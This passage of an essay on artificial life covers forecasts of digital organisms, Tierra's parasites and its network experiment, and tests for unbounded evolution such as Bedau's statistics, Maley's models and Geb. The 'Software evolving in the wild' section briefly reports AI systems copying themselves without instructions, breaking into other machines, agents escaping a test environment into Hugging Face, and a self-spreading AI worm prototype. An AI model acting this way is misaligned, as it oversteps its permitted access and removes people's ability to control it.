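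The other half of the forecast concerned organisms made of carbon. Farmer and Belin thought the main obstacle to making them would be understanding the genome well enough to know what a given change would do. IAI's *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab* reports that in September 2025 Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute in California announced the first synthetic species designed entirely with AI. Designing a working genome is real progress against that obstacle. But the species was a virus that infects bacteria, so it too depends on a host, and Farmer and Belin placed viruses midway between living and non-living things.

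### Evolution by design

Farmer and Belin also predicted something resembling self-modifying agents. They expected artificial organisms to evolve in a partly Lamarckian way, after the French naturalist Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during life. In their version, a giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and edits the genes, rather than lengthening its offspring's necks by stretching its own. People would at first edit the "genomes" of programs for commercial purposes, and more intelligent programs would later edit their own. Change would be extremely fast, because design would replace random guessing.

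Lo and Zhao credit Farmer and Belin with anticipating this, and give the argument a mathematical form. In the model, the members of a lineage choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The lineage grows fastest if the share choosing each action equals the probability that it will succeed. When those probabilities change, a population whose behaviour is fixed at birth adapts only as the few individuals with the right mixture multiply, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare at first. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, the population no longer depends on those few. It adapts faster still if agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided learning is effective enough.

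The model supports the conditional part of the forecast, that evolution by design would be fast. It does not predict when programs will control their own reproduction. Lo and Zhao also prove that if agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, searching through more variants only brings the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Software evolving in the wild

Programs that write most of a company's code are still not a population evolving by itself. In *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that AI may soon become able to evolve. Boudry thinks they overstate how close the danger is, and argues that people still decide which AI systems are copied and which are discarded. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026),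 the three cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other machines to do so, but they accept that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

A commenter on Boudry's follow-up essay, *What Does AI Want?*, objected that OpenAI's agents had already escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is good evidence that agents can act outside their limits, but evolution requires copies that inherit differences and multiply at different rates because of them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems receive computing power and so which lineages grow.

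Copying alone may come sooner. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that self-replicating AI could arrive soon, and researchers have begun to study it directly in work such as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). The closest thing to Farmer and Belin's evolving virus is a laboratory prototype of a computer worm that learns as it spreads, described in June in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026).

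If artificial organisms do appear after 2040, people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true, especially as Farmer and Belin expected them to arrive gradually. Rana and Singh suggest a more practical test for AI systems, with five properties to look for:

- the system can create copies of itself or start new instances;
- its instructions, memories or code persist from one copy to the next;
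- something makes the copies vary;
- some pressure favours certain variants over others;
- the system has access to outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computers.

If a forecaster named such properties and added that no person should choose which organisms survive, the forecast could be proved right or wrong without agreement on what life is.

### A forecast and a claim of achievement

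Farmer and Belin also wrote that the easy answer to when artificial life would emerge was that it already had, because computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms existed. But they added that neither was self-sufficient, since both needed people to create them.

Anyone can immediately check a claim that a system already has some property. If the system lacks the property, the claim is false, even if other systems later gain it. Spafford could judge whether computer viruses were alive by examining the viruses of the time. Farmer and Belin's forecast is about 2040 to 2090, so it can't be checked this way yet. The absence of artificial organisms in 2026 does not refute it, and AI's success at writing code does not fulfil it.

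A dated forecast can lose credibility before its last year. Suppose someone is 80% confident that artificial organisms will appear between 2040 and 2090, with every year equally likely, and gives a 20% chance that they will not appear by 2090. Their absence in 2026 is no reason to lower the 80%, because the period has not begun. If there are still none in 2065, half of the 80 percentage points have been ruled out. That leaves 40 points for their appearance by 2090 and 20 against, so confidence should fall to 40 out of 60, or 67%. If there are none by 2080, it should fall to 16 out of 36, or 44%. This calculation is impossible for the evolving virus that Farmer and Belin expected "eventually", because they gave no period for it.

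## Tierra and the plan for a digital nature reserve

Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, set out to write a self-copying program that could evolve. Farmer and Belin thought computer viruses were too fragile to do so. Ray had spent years studying vines in the Costa Rican rainforest, where evolution was far too slow to watch.

According to a 2021 profile in the magazine Grow by Ginkgo, Ray first heard of self-copying programs as a graduate student, from a Go player in a Harvard cafeteria, and bought his first computer in 1988. Langton's group at Los Alamos told him his plan was hopeless because computer languages were too brittle. Ray pointed out that most mutations are disastrous for organisms too, and evolution needs only an occasional one that helps. On 3 January 1990 he left his system, Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), running overnight, and by morning its memory was full of programs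 he had not written.

### A computer designed for evolution

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains that hardly any of the possible programs in ordinary machine languages work. Ray therefore designed a computer, simulated in software, with a language that tolerates change better. He took two of the language's features from molecular biology.

Tierra's language has a small vocabulary, as DNA does. DNA has 64 three-letter "words", which cells translate into 20 amino acids, and Tierra's language has 32 instructions, each written in five bits. Instructions in other machine languages contain numbers, such as memory addresses, and each different number makes a different instruction. Counted this way, the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory, has about 10¹¹ instructions. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs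 one has to build it by flipping and shifting bits. All 32 patterns of five bits are valid instructions, so a flipped bit always turns one instruction into another.

The other feature is addressing by template. An ordinary program might jump to position 5,012, and the jump goes wrong as soon as the code moves. Protein molecules have no addresses and connect when their shapes fit together. Tierra imitates this with two instructions, written here as 0 and 1, that do nothing except form patterns. If a jump instruction is followed by 0 0 0 1, the computer searches in both directions for the nearest 1 1 1 0, the complementary pattern, and continues from there. If it finds none within a set distance, it ignores the jump.

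The programs share a block of memory that Ray called the soup, usually 60,000 instructions long. Each has its own simulated processor. Only the program itself can write in its own block of memory, and it can request one more block for its offspring. But any program can read another's code, and even run it. Two queues manage the population:

- The slicer gives each program a short turn on the real processor. If all turns are equally long, short programs have an advantage. Ray could remove it by making the turns proportional to the programs' length.
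- The reaper removes programs once the soup is about 80% full, beginning at the top of its queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up a place when one of its instructions causes an error, and down a place when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions.

In general, then, the oldest programs go first, and faulty ones go sooner. The reaper frees a program's memory without erasing its code.

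Tierra mutates programs in two main ways. For every 10,000 instructions it executes, it flips one randomly chosen bit in the soup. It also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so an 80-instruction program has roughly a 3% to 8% chance of a copying error each time it reproduces. Instructions also occasionally give a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

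Ray started each run with the ancestor, a single program of 80 instructions. He had originally written it to debug the system, and gave it no ability except to copy itself, which it does in four steps:

1. It finds the pattern 1 1 1 1, which marks its beginning, and the pattern 1 1 1 0, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to calculate its length, and requests a block of memory of that size.
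3. It calls its copying routine, which begins with the pattern 1 1 0 0 and copies the code into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy receives a processor of its own, and the original goes back to request another block.

The ancestor executes 839 instructions to reproduce the first time and 813 each time after that. After Tierra has executed about 400,000 instructions in total, the soup contains about 375 programs and the reaper starts operating.

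### How one flipped bit makes a parasite

Instruction 42 of the ancestor is the third symbol in the pattern that marks the copying routine. If a mutation flips the instruction's last bit, the pattern changes from 1 1 0 0 to 1 1 1 0, which marks the end of the program.

```
Ancestor    1111 ...... 1100 [copying routine] 1110    calculates its length as 80
Mutant      1111 ...... 1110 [copying routine] 1110    calculates its length as 45
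Offspring   1111 ...... 1110                           calculates its length as 45
```

The mutant still has 80 instructions, but when it searches for its end, it finds the false marker first. It therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only instructions 0 to 44 into its offspring, which has no copying routine.

On its own, the offspring could not reproduce. But it still has the instruction that calls the copying routine, and that instruction starts a search for 1 1 0 0 over a distance of 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor is close enough, the search finds the ancestor's marker, and the offspring's processor starts running the ancestor's routine. The routine copies the block that the processor's registers point to. Those registers hold the offspring's position and length, so the result is another program of 45 instructions.

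Ray called these programs parasites, and they usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A parasite does not directly harm its host, because the host keeps its own processor and its code is unchanged. But a parasite's 45 instructions take less time to copy than a host's 80, so where selection favours short programs, parasites multiply until hosts become scarce. The parasites' calls then fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. When Ray ran hosts and parasites together with mutation turned off, their numbers rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

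### Immunity, hyper-parasites and cheats

Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, although the same parasite could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. A parasite of 51 instructions later got around the resistance, but the 14 other parasites of that length that Ray tested against the resistant hosts all failed.

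Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. Their copying routine did not return control to the program that called it. When a parasite's processor entered the routine, it continued into the hyper-parasite's own code, which reset the processor's registers to the hyper-parasite's position and length. The processor then copied the hyper-parasite from that point on, and the parasites died out.

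This left a soup of close relatives, in which programs appeared that could reproduce only in groups. They had 61 instructions, 24% fewer than the ancestor. To measure itself, such a program jumps to a pattern at the end of the program just before it in memory. The processor then runs off the end of that neighbour and into the beginning of the program that made the jump. This fails if there is no similar neighbour. Cheats of only 27 instructions then appeared between the cooperating programs, where they caught the processor as it passed and used it to copy themselves.

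Ray had programmed none of this, and somebody had to run Tierra to discover it, so it counts as weak emergence in Bedau's sense. But Ray had built in the conditions that made it possible. He let programs run one another's code and designed a search that reached into neighbouring programs, so changing a single bit was enough to turn a host's offspring into a parasite.

Ray used Peter Cariani's definition, under which something emerges when a system stops behaving as the observer's model of it predicts. Unlike Bedau's definition, this one depends on what the observer expected. One of Ray's examples was a group of programs that had lost the marker at their end and calculated their length by doubling the distance from their beginning to a pattern in the middle. Ray argued that the pattern had come to mean "centre". Cariani's most demanding kind of emergence requires new standards of fitness.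 Ray thought Tierra met this requirement too, because programs that had at first only needed to copy themselves efficiently now also had to exploit other programs or resist them.

Parasites also affected how many kinds of program could coexist. Ray put hosts of 20 lengths into a soup without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one kind of parasite, 16 lengths remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite's. He reported only one run of each, but the result resembles what ecologists see when a predator keeps the strongest competitor from taking over.

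### What Ray claimed

Ray wanted to "synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as living if it was "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution", though he admitted that people were unlikely to agree on any definition. He excluded computer viruses because they were unlikely ever to evolve. He included Tierra because it had produced communities of programs "exhibiting open-ended evolution by natural selection". He concluded that "it is rather easy to create life", both because Tierra had done this and because he had succeeded with the first creature and the first language he designed.

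He was more modest about what Tierra had achieved, calling it a first step and comparing its programs to the self-copying molecules that may have preceded cells. Tierra still fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, the relatively sudden appearance of dozens of major groups of animals more than 500 million years ago.

Part of the claim is well supported. Over several days, an automatic archive collected more than 29,000 different self-copying programs of over 300 lengths, so Ray had largely solved the problem of brittleness that Farmer and Belin considered central. The programs also evolved by natural selection in a fairly strict sense, because nobody scored them or chose which ones would reproduce.

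The evidence that this evolution was open-ended is much weaker. Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, about two days of computing at the speed he gives for larger machines. In long runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, program lengths stayed between 80 and 89 instructions while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over. Ray had not seen these communities evolve programs substantially longer than that.

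Two of the communities died out soon after their most common programs grew even longer, probably because of copying errors. If one bit flips for every 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 1,000 instructions averages one error per copy, and few copies are exact. In a separate run that selected for size, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions, though longer programs do not necessarily have new abilities.

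Ray also counted the different program lengths that appeared. A run of 2.56 billion instructions produced 1,180 lengths, 367 of which reached a population of at least five. This shows that variety kept appearing, but open-ended evolution requires new adaptations, and a program can change length without gaining one. No two-day run could have shown that new adaptations would keep appearing. Longer runs could count against the claim, though, if the programs stopped producing anything new.

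### When the novelty ran out

Carlo Maley, a biologist who built his own evolving models, remarked that later runs of Tierra showed turnover without real growth in diversity after the first parasites appeared. New programs replaced old ones, but the number of ways a program could survive and copy itself stayed about the same.

Ray reached a similar conclusion in 2000, reporting in *Evolution of Complexity* that after a long period of rich evolution Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community as a whole had arguably become more complex before then, but the individual programs generally had not. This amounts to withdrawing the 1991 report of open-ended evolution, although Ray did not present it that way.

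A system that always ends in permanent stasis is hardly capable of open-ended evolution, so by Ray's 1991 definition Tierra's programs were not alive. But his definition had changed by 1998, when he called evolution "the defining property of life" in *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, without requiring it to be open-ended. In his interview with Grow by Ginkgo, he defined life as "anything that self-replicates and evolves", and when asked whether Tierra's creatures had really been alive he answered "Absolutely". The newer definition is close to Maynard Smith's and is quite defensible, but it requires much less than the 1991 one. Given what happened in Tierra, the strong claim is tenable only under the newer definition.

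Ray attributed the stasis to the lack of any advantage for more complicated programs in Tierra. A program of 20 to 60 instructions will beat a longer, more sophisticated one because it takes less time to copy. Parasites and cheats changed this for a while by making other abilities useful, but the programs had a limited number of ways to exploit one another.

Tim Taylor built a related system called Cosmos for his 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*. He attributed the underlying problem to the small number of kinds of interaction such systems allow, all fixed in advance by the designer. A Tierran program can do little except run a neighbour's code or compete with it for memory and processor time. The processor that runs it lies outside the soup and cannot evolve. Living organisms, by contrast, are made of the same matter as their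 surroundings, so almost any physical property can become a new means of interaction. For example, when some animals began to detect light, being visible became dangerous for others, and camouflage became useful.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Ray tried a more demanding environment, which might give programs a reason to be complex if that is all they lack. If Taylor is right, such an environment will probably only delay the stasis unless programs can also develop kinds of interaction that nobody designed.

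### A nature reserve on the internet

In 1993 Ray took leave from Delaware to join ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto with funding from the telecommunications industry. He estimated that a single computer with a complex enough environment would cost $300 million, according to an article published at the time in a California Academy of Sciences magazine. He proposed instead to borrow spare processing time on thousands of ordinary computers.

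*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes a plan for volunteers to install Tierra on computers connected to the internet, where it would run in the background and use only spare processor time. Programs could travel between these machines. Ray aimed to set off "a digital analog to the Cambrian explosion", in which programs made of several cooperating parts would become more diverse and complex without human guidance.

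Ray expected complex programs to have an advantage on the network because conditions on it were uneven. Most machines would have more spare processing time at night, while their users slept, so programs might migrate around the planet to stay on the dark side. They would do better if they could also detect idle machines and avoid crowded ones. Once programs had such abilities, they would have to adapt to one another, and Ray thought this could drive complexity much further. He compared it to rainforests on white sand. The physical surroundings are only sand, air, water and sunlight, but hundreds of thousands of species live there, mostly adapted to other species.

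Ray also promised products that companies could sell. "Digital naturalists" would explore the reserve, capture useful programs, breed them, and sterilise them so that they could no longer multiply. Ray did not want to specify in advance what evolution should produce. He argued that someone who knew only algae would never have thought of asking for corn, and could not have bred algae into corn even with a full description of it. He expected the programs to be useless for accounting, which requires exact answers, and thought they would be most useful for navigating networks.

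He said openly that nobody knew whether evolution in a computer could reach such complexity, or how long it would take, though he thought a few years would be enough to get a sense of the possibilities. If complexity did begin to evolve, he thought the reserve should become a permanent part of the internet. He asked volunteers for a long-term commitment and acknowledged that their support would at first depend on their faith in evolution. *Welcome to the Tierra home page* lists a grant for the reserve from the Rex Foundation, the charity of the rock band the Grateful Dead.

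The plan also had to be safe. Ray had warned in 1991 that self-copying code able to evolve on real computers might become a virus that nobody could eradicate. Tierra's programs run only on its simulated computer, and to a real one they are just data, like the text of an e-mail. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, a program could move only between participating machines, because the system replaced any address the program requested with the closest match among them. Sun Microsystems, a computer manufacturer, hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project.

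This reassurance is somewhat at odds with the strong claim. Defenders of living software stress that a program uses a real machine's resources, but Ray told volunteers that Tierra's programs could not sense the real machines or network.

### What the network experiment produced

The first trial of a moderate-sized network took place around a project workshop. *A network experiment* describes how Ray asked several institutions to lend computers, and a Swiss university offered 20. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) reports that by early 1998 the network had grown to about 150 machines at seven institutions in Japan, the United States and Europe. This was a respectable experiment, but much smaller than the proposed network of thousands of volunteers.

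Ray narrowed the aim as well. He compared the cells of an animal, which have the same genes but use different ones, with the threads of a program, which are separate processes running parts of the same code at the same time. Two threads counted as different cell types if they ran different parts of the code. The new ancestor had two types. In its later form, two cells copied the program and eight collected information about other machines and chose where to send the offspring. Ray set two goals:

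- Both cell types should survive natural selection.
- Evolution should then add at least one more.

Ray added an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals, to prevent small programs from taking over by staying where they were. Only programs that sent copies to other machines could survive for long. Tierra also stopped for ten minutes whenever someone touched the machine's keyboard or mouse, so the time available to programs differed from machine to machine. In one two-day test, 37% of the speed readings from other machines were zero, which meant that a program sent to a machine with that reading would be lost.

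In the first tests, the cells that gathered information stopped doing anything useful within days and then disappeared. The surviving programs had only copying cells and sent their offspring to machines chosen at random. Ray (1997) wrote that "we may consider the results to be negative" for keeping different cell types. Random travel worked well and used few resources. Ray suspected that the machines' speeds changed too erratically for his ancestor program to predict, or that its method of choosing machines was not good enough.

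Programming errors caused part of the trouble. One error let every program see only about the first 15 machines on the list, however large the network was. After Joseph Hart, Ray's colleague at ATR, fixed several such bugs in November 1997, both cell types survived for long periods, which met the first goal. This also showed that natural selection can preserve a fairly elaborate ability in a digital organism when the ability helps, and that the earlier failures were weaker evidence against the whole idea than they had seemed. But Ray had written this ability into the ancestor himself, so its survival did not show that evolution could have produced it.

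Evolution did change the code Ray had written. *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* (Ray and Hart, 1999) describes a variety of methods that evolved for finding processor time on the network. The second goal followed in 2000, when Ray reported that the information-gathering cells in one program had split their work between two groups, so the program had three cell types instead of two. Ray considered this the first sign that the network could produce the kind of increase behind the Cambrian explosion. He also noted that the analysis was difficult and only partly automatic, because some differences between threads are trivial.

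One additional cell type is a real result, and Ray had named it in advance as his measure of success. But it is far short of the explosion of diversity in the proposal. Animals have many kinds of cell, and Ray had hoped for a process that continued. The increase from two types to three could be the start of such a process, or it could be that no further types would ever appear.

### How the project ended

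Meanwhile, programs that travelled across the network were using a great deal of bandwidth. In February 1997 someone complained that Tierra was flooding the network with messages, and Ray moved the tests back to ATR's own machines. During a full test that August, Tierra accounted for up to half the traffic at some sites.

Ray and Hart (1999), in *Tierra Tutorial*, called the shortage of bandwidth "the greatest technical problem" in the work. They had not released the network version to the public, partly because of this shortage and partly because they could not control who joined during testing. They hoped to release it by the summer of 2000, and their ultimate goal was still a permanent wildlife reserve.

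The large public reserve seems never to have opened, and the work tapered off. The latest software release on the Tierra home page, available with and without the network, dates from March 2004. The page still carries the announcement "The Network Tierra experiment has begun" and has no notice that it ended. *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications* lists a first group of papers on simulated snake-like robots from 2004 and a paper on psychedelic drugs and the brain from 2010. It also includes a 2001 overview of Tierra's years at ATR and a short 2012 chapter on the network version, so Ray did not abandon the subject entirely.

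Ray did report failures along the way. He called the early network results negative within weeks of the tests, and in 1998 he wrote that the digital medium might be "a poorer medium" that could never support evolution as rich as life's. In 2000 he added that evolution in computers had accomplished very little, and that its organisms had never contained more than a few thousand bits of genetic information. He would consider it a spectacular success if its potential came within several orders of magnitude of organic evolution's, but the idea would lose its appeal if it fell ten orders short. He saw no evidence either way, and described the vision as still "waiting for realization or disproof".

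More than twenty years later, Grow by Ginkgo reported that the networked version faltered because the organisms reproduced so quickly that bandwidth became crushingly expensive. This agrees with what Ray and Hart wrote in 1999, and it explains why the reserve did not reach thousands of machines. It does not explain why evolution added so little on the roughly 150 machines that took part, or why there was stasis in the original Tierra, which ran on a single computer and needed no bandwidth.

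The network experiment therefore never tested the 1995 proposal at its intended size. A supporter of the reserve can still argue that a few thousand machines might have made the difference, much as a believer in Conway's living patterns can ask for a larger board. But Ray wrote in 2000 that merely scaling up the original Tierra would "certainly not" produce complexity or an escape from stasis. He placed his hopes in the network's uneven conditions, which the smaller experiment did have.

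## The test for unbounded evolution and the programs that passed it

Thomas Ray judged Tierra's evolution to be open-ended from what he saw in runs lasting a few days, and later found that the runs always ended in stasis. Mark Bedau and the physicist Norman Packard had meanwhile been developing a measurement that depended less on a builder's impressions, and with Emile Snyder they turned it into a test. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) starts from the idea that a useful innovation tends to last, because the organisms that inherit it survive. The three measured how long inherited things lasted, then subtracted what luck alone would have produced.

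### Counting what lasts

The researcher first chooses which units to count, which Bedau and colleagues called components. A component can be a gene, a genotype (an organism's complete genetic code) or a family of species. The same system can fall into different classes depending on this choice. The choice of metric matters in a similar way in the later dispute over language models.

Each component has a counter that goes up by one in every time step in which the component exists, and returns to zero if it dies out. The test uses three statistics:

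- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components that exist at time t.
- Mean cumulative activity is the sum of all the counters divided by D(t).
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that lie within a narrow band, again divided by D(t). The band sits around the lowest value at which a component has probably survived because it is useful.

Suppose a population starts with genotypes P and Q. R appears at step 2, Q dies out before step 3, and S appears at step 4. The band for new activity contains only the value 3.

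| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter of P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Counter of Q | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter of R | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Counter of S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Diversity | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of counters | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The sum stays at 5 between steps 2 and 3 because P and R gain a point each while Q's two points disappear. At step 4 the counters add up to 8, so the mean across the three genotypes is 2.67. R has just reached 3, so new activity is 3 ÷ 3, or 1. At step 5 no counter is in the band, so new activity falls to zero, but it will rise again if S survives one more step.

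### The neutral shadow

A useless genotype can also last a long time by luck. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues gave each run a neutral shadow, a second population whose creatures have no position, food or behaviour. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow creature reproduces, with the same chance of mutation, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. The shadow has no natural selection, so any genotype that lasts there does so by chance.

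The researcher subtracts the shadow's activity from the real run's, and if nothing is left, the run gives no evidence of adaptation. The researcher also uses the shadow to set the band for new activity. Low counter values are relatively more common in the shadow and high ones in the real run, so the band is set around the value that is equally common in both. In one run this value was 210,000, and the band went from 170,000 to 250,000.

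Bedau and colleagues then sorted evolving systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

The sum of the counters equals diversity multiplied by mean activity, so in class 3 it grows without limit as more and more components accumulate. "Unbounded" has an exact meaning here. A statistic f is unbounded if

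limit, as t → ∞, of (highest value of f so far ÷ t) > 0

In other words, its record value has to keep growing at least in proportion to time. This is quite demanding, because growth that never stops can still fail the test. If diversity grew as the square root of time, it would reach 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, and would keep growing forever. But the ratio of diversity to time would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 and on towards zero, so the diversity would count as bounded. No finite run can establish what happens at infinity, so in practice researchers judged the trend from graphs.

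### Echo and the fossil record

The computer scientist John Holland built Echo, the program in the comparison, to illustrate how natural selection can create complex structures. Its agents have chromosomes made of letters, which also serve as their food. An agent reproduces once it has collected enough letters to copy its chromosome. When two agents meet, they may fight, trade or mate, depending on how well certain stretches of their letters match. The winner of a fight takes the loser's letters. Agents also lose letters to a tax, which represents what an organism uses up to stay alive.

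Bedau and colleagues varied Echo's mutation rate, tax and probability of interaction across the whole range in which agents could survive. With almost no mutation, one genotype filled the world. When mutation was almost certain, nearly every offspring had a new genotype, and none lasted long enough to show any adaptive value. Both extremes belonged to class 1. Echo reached class 2 when mutation was moderate, the tax was fairly high and agents interacted often. Its diversity always levelled off, so it never reached class 3.

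The data for life on Earth came from two fossil catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Despite several mass extinctions, the number of families rose over more than 500 million years. New activity stayed positive and mean activity was bounded, which put the fossil record in class 3.

The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the components were genotypes in Echo but whole families in the fossil record, and the fossils had no neutral shadow. Bedau and colleagues argued that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving any fossils. But if lineages split and died out purely at random, some would also last a long time and leave fossils. Recent rocks also contain more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity, as Bedau and colleagues acknowledged. But neither problem explains why Echo's diversity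 levelled off, which was enough to keep it out of class 3.

Other programs had done no better. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had tested Bugs, in which simulated agents search for food, and Evita, a relative of Tierra whose programs cannot run one another's code. The sum of the counters showed a lasting rise in the fossil record but not in either program. By 1998 Bedau, Snyder and Packard suspected that no existing artificial system belonged to class 3, and they ranked creating one "among the very highest priorities of the field".

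### Maley's toy models

Carlo Maley took up the challenge in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) with four deliberately simple models, which he called Urmodels. They use a grid of 256 by 256 squares, each with room for one species, and a species is a string of 32 bits. A run stops when half the squares are full.

In Urmodel 1, species mutate as they spread into empty squares. Diversity grows steadily, but no species is fitter than another, so the model behaves exactly like its shadow. Urmodel 2 favours species that differ from their neighbours, and its new activity falls towards zero.

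Urmodel 3 has parasites and hosts. Every square has a host with a fixed string of bits, and a parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match the host's. If the strings had only four bits, a parasite 1001 on a host 1011 would score three. Each run begins with a single parasite that matches none of its host's 32 bits, and then follows these rules:

- Each new parasite has a one in ten chance of a mutation that flips one bit.
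- It can replace the parasite in a neighbouring square if it matches the host there at least as well.
- If the neighbouring host has never had a parasite, it has a one in ten chance of getting in.

Maley averaged 50 runs and found that diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose. He called Urmodel 3 the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity, but acknowledged that new activity was still lower in the model than in its shadow when the runs stopped. It was rising in the model and falling in the shadow, and Maley saw no reason why the curves would not cross in a longer run. Alastair Channon, who later tested a program of his own, saw no reason to think they would. A run on a larger grid could have settled the disagreement.

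Maley had also relaxed the test. He argued that every world, including Earth, has a maximum diversity set by its matter and energy, and that life on Earth is still far below its maximum. He therefore required unbounded growth only until a model approached its limits. This is sensible, since a computer with finite memory can never meet the formal definition. But Maley admitted that many existing artificial life programs would probably pass the relaxed test if their worlds took long enough to fill up.

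Maley wrote that "no one would be satisfied with Urmodel 3" as an open-ended system, although it had passed the test, and concluded that the definition lacked something. The model's niches were squares on a grid that he had supplied, whereas living organisms create niches for one another. Its products would also never surprise anybody, because a parasite could only become a better match for a string of bits. He suggested requiring that the complexity of the most complex organisms increase without limit, if someone could find a workable way to measure it.

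Urmodel 4, in which the hosts evolve defences, revealed a different fault in the test. A successful parasite spreads, the hosts adapt to it, and it dies out. Genotypes therefore lasted for less time on average than in the shadow, although selection was strong. A test that measures adaptation by survival can miss it when evolution is fast. Maley proposed also counting young components that spread faster than they would by chance.

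### Geb

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Channon reported that his program Geb had passed the test. Geb's world is a 20-by-20 grid with at most 400 agents. Genes control how each agent's neural network grows, and the network can make the agent turn, move forward, mate or kill. The network's inputs are signals from the networks of nearby agents. Geb doesn't score agents, and how well an agent does depends entirely on what it and other agents do.

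The first successful species turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill, and its members' signals kept one another moving. Rebels evolved next, and they turned to face the circling agents and attacked them. After that, most networks were too complicated for Channon to work out what they did.

The components Channon chose were parts of the genetic rules that build the networks, and he counted only rules in use. A typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity was bounded, as it had to be in such a small world. But mean activity kept rising, much faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive.

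The 1998 table has no row for this combination. Bedau and colleagues noted in a footnote to it that unbounded mean activity would also make the sum of the counters grow forever, although they had never seen this happen. Channon therefore counted Geb as a variety of class 3. Geb passed differently from the fossil record, where the number of families grew. The number of rules in Geb at any one time stayed about the same, but many of them lasted for longer and longer.

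Seventeen of the 20 runs gave this result. In two of the other three, the population nearly died out, and in the third, a mutation stopped the only species from reproducing. Channon blamed the small population for all three.

He then thought it prudent to look for weaknesses in the test, and found two. One was that the shadow drifts. After millions of steps of random selection, its rules have little in common with Geb's. A mutation in Geb often turns a useful rule into a similar one that also works, but the shadow has few useful rules to start from. The two populations then differ in more than selection, so the shadow is no longer a fair control.

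The other weakness was that the test used a mean. Suppose a population always has ten components, nine of them about 5 steps old and one that has survived since the beginning. After a million steps the mean age is about 100,000 and still rising, although nine of the ten components are as short-lived as ever and the median is still about 5. When Channon calculated the median for Geb and subtracted the shadow's, the result seemed to level off, which would mean that Geb had failed the test. He did not trust this result either, because it relied on the same drifting shadow, and he judged the results inconclusive.

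Channon dealt with both problems in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). Every 1,000 steps, the program resets the shadow to a copy of the real population. A component then gains a point if it survives to the next check in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. If it survives in both, its score stays the same, so a rule earns no points merely for being hard to lose. Geb passed this stricter test on its median as well as its mean, although three of the 20 new runs nearly died out and two stagnated.

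Channon also reported that two other researchers, Stout and Spector, had tried and failed to get systems that were obviously unlike life into the unbounded class. This is good evidence that the revised test is hard to pass by accident. However, passing the test does not show what new behaviours evolved in Geb. In practice, these became impossible to understand or even identify, which Channon considered the program's main weakness. He concluded only that there was "reason to believe" that Geb's evolution was unbounded.

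### Ecolab

Ecolab, by the Australian researcher Russell Standish, models populations rather than individual organisms. It uses equations from ecology to track how many species rise and fall in number as they eat one another and compete, and new species appear by mutation. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (2000), Standish found that Ecolab's diversity was bounded at every mutation rate he tried.

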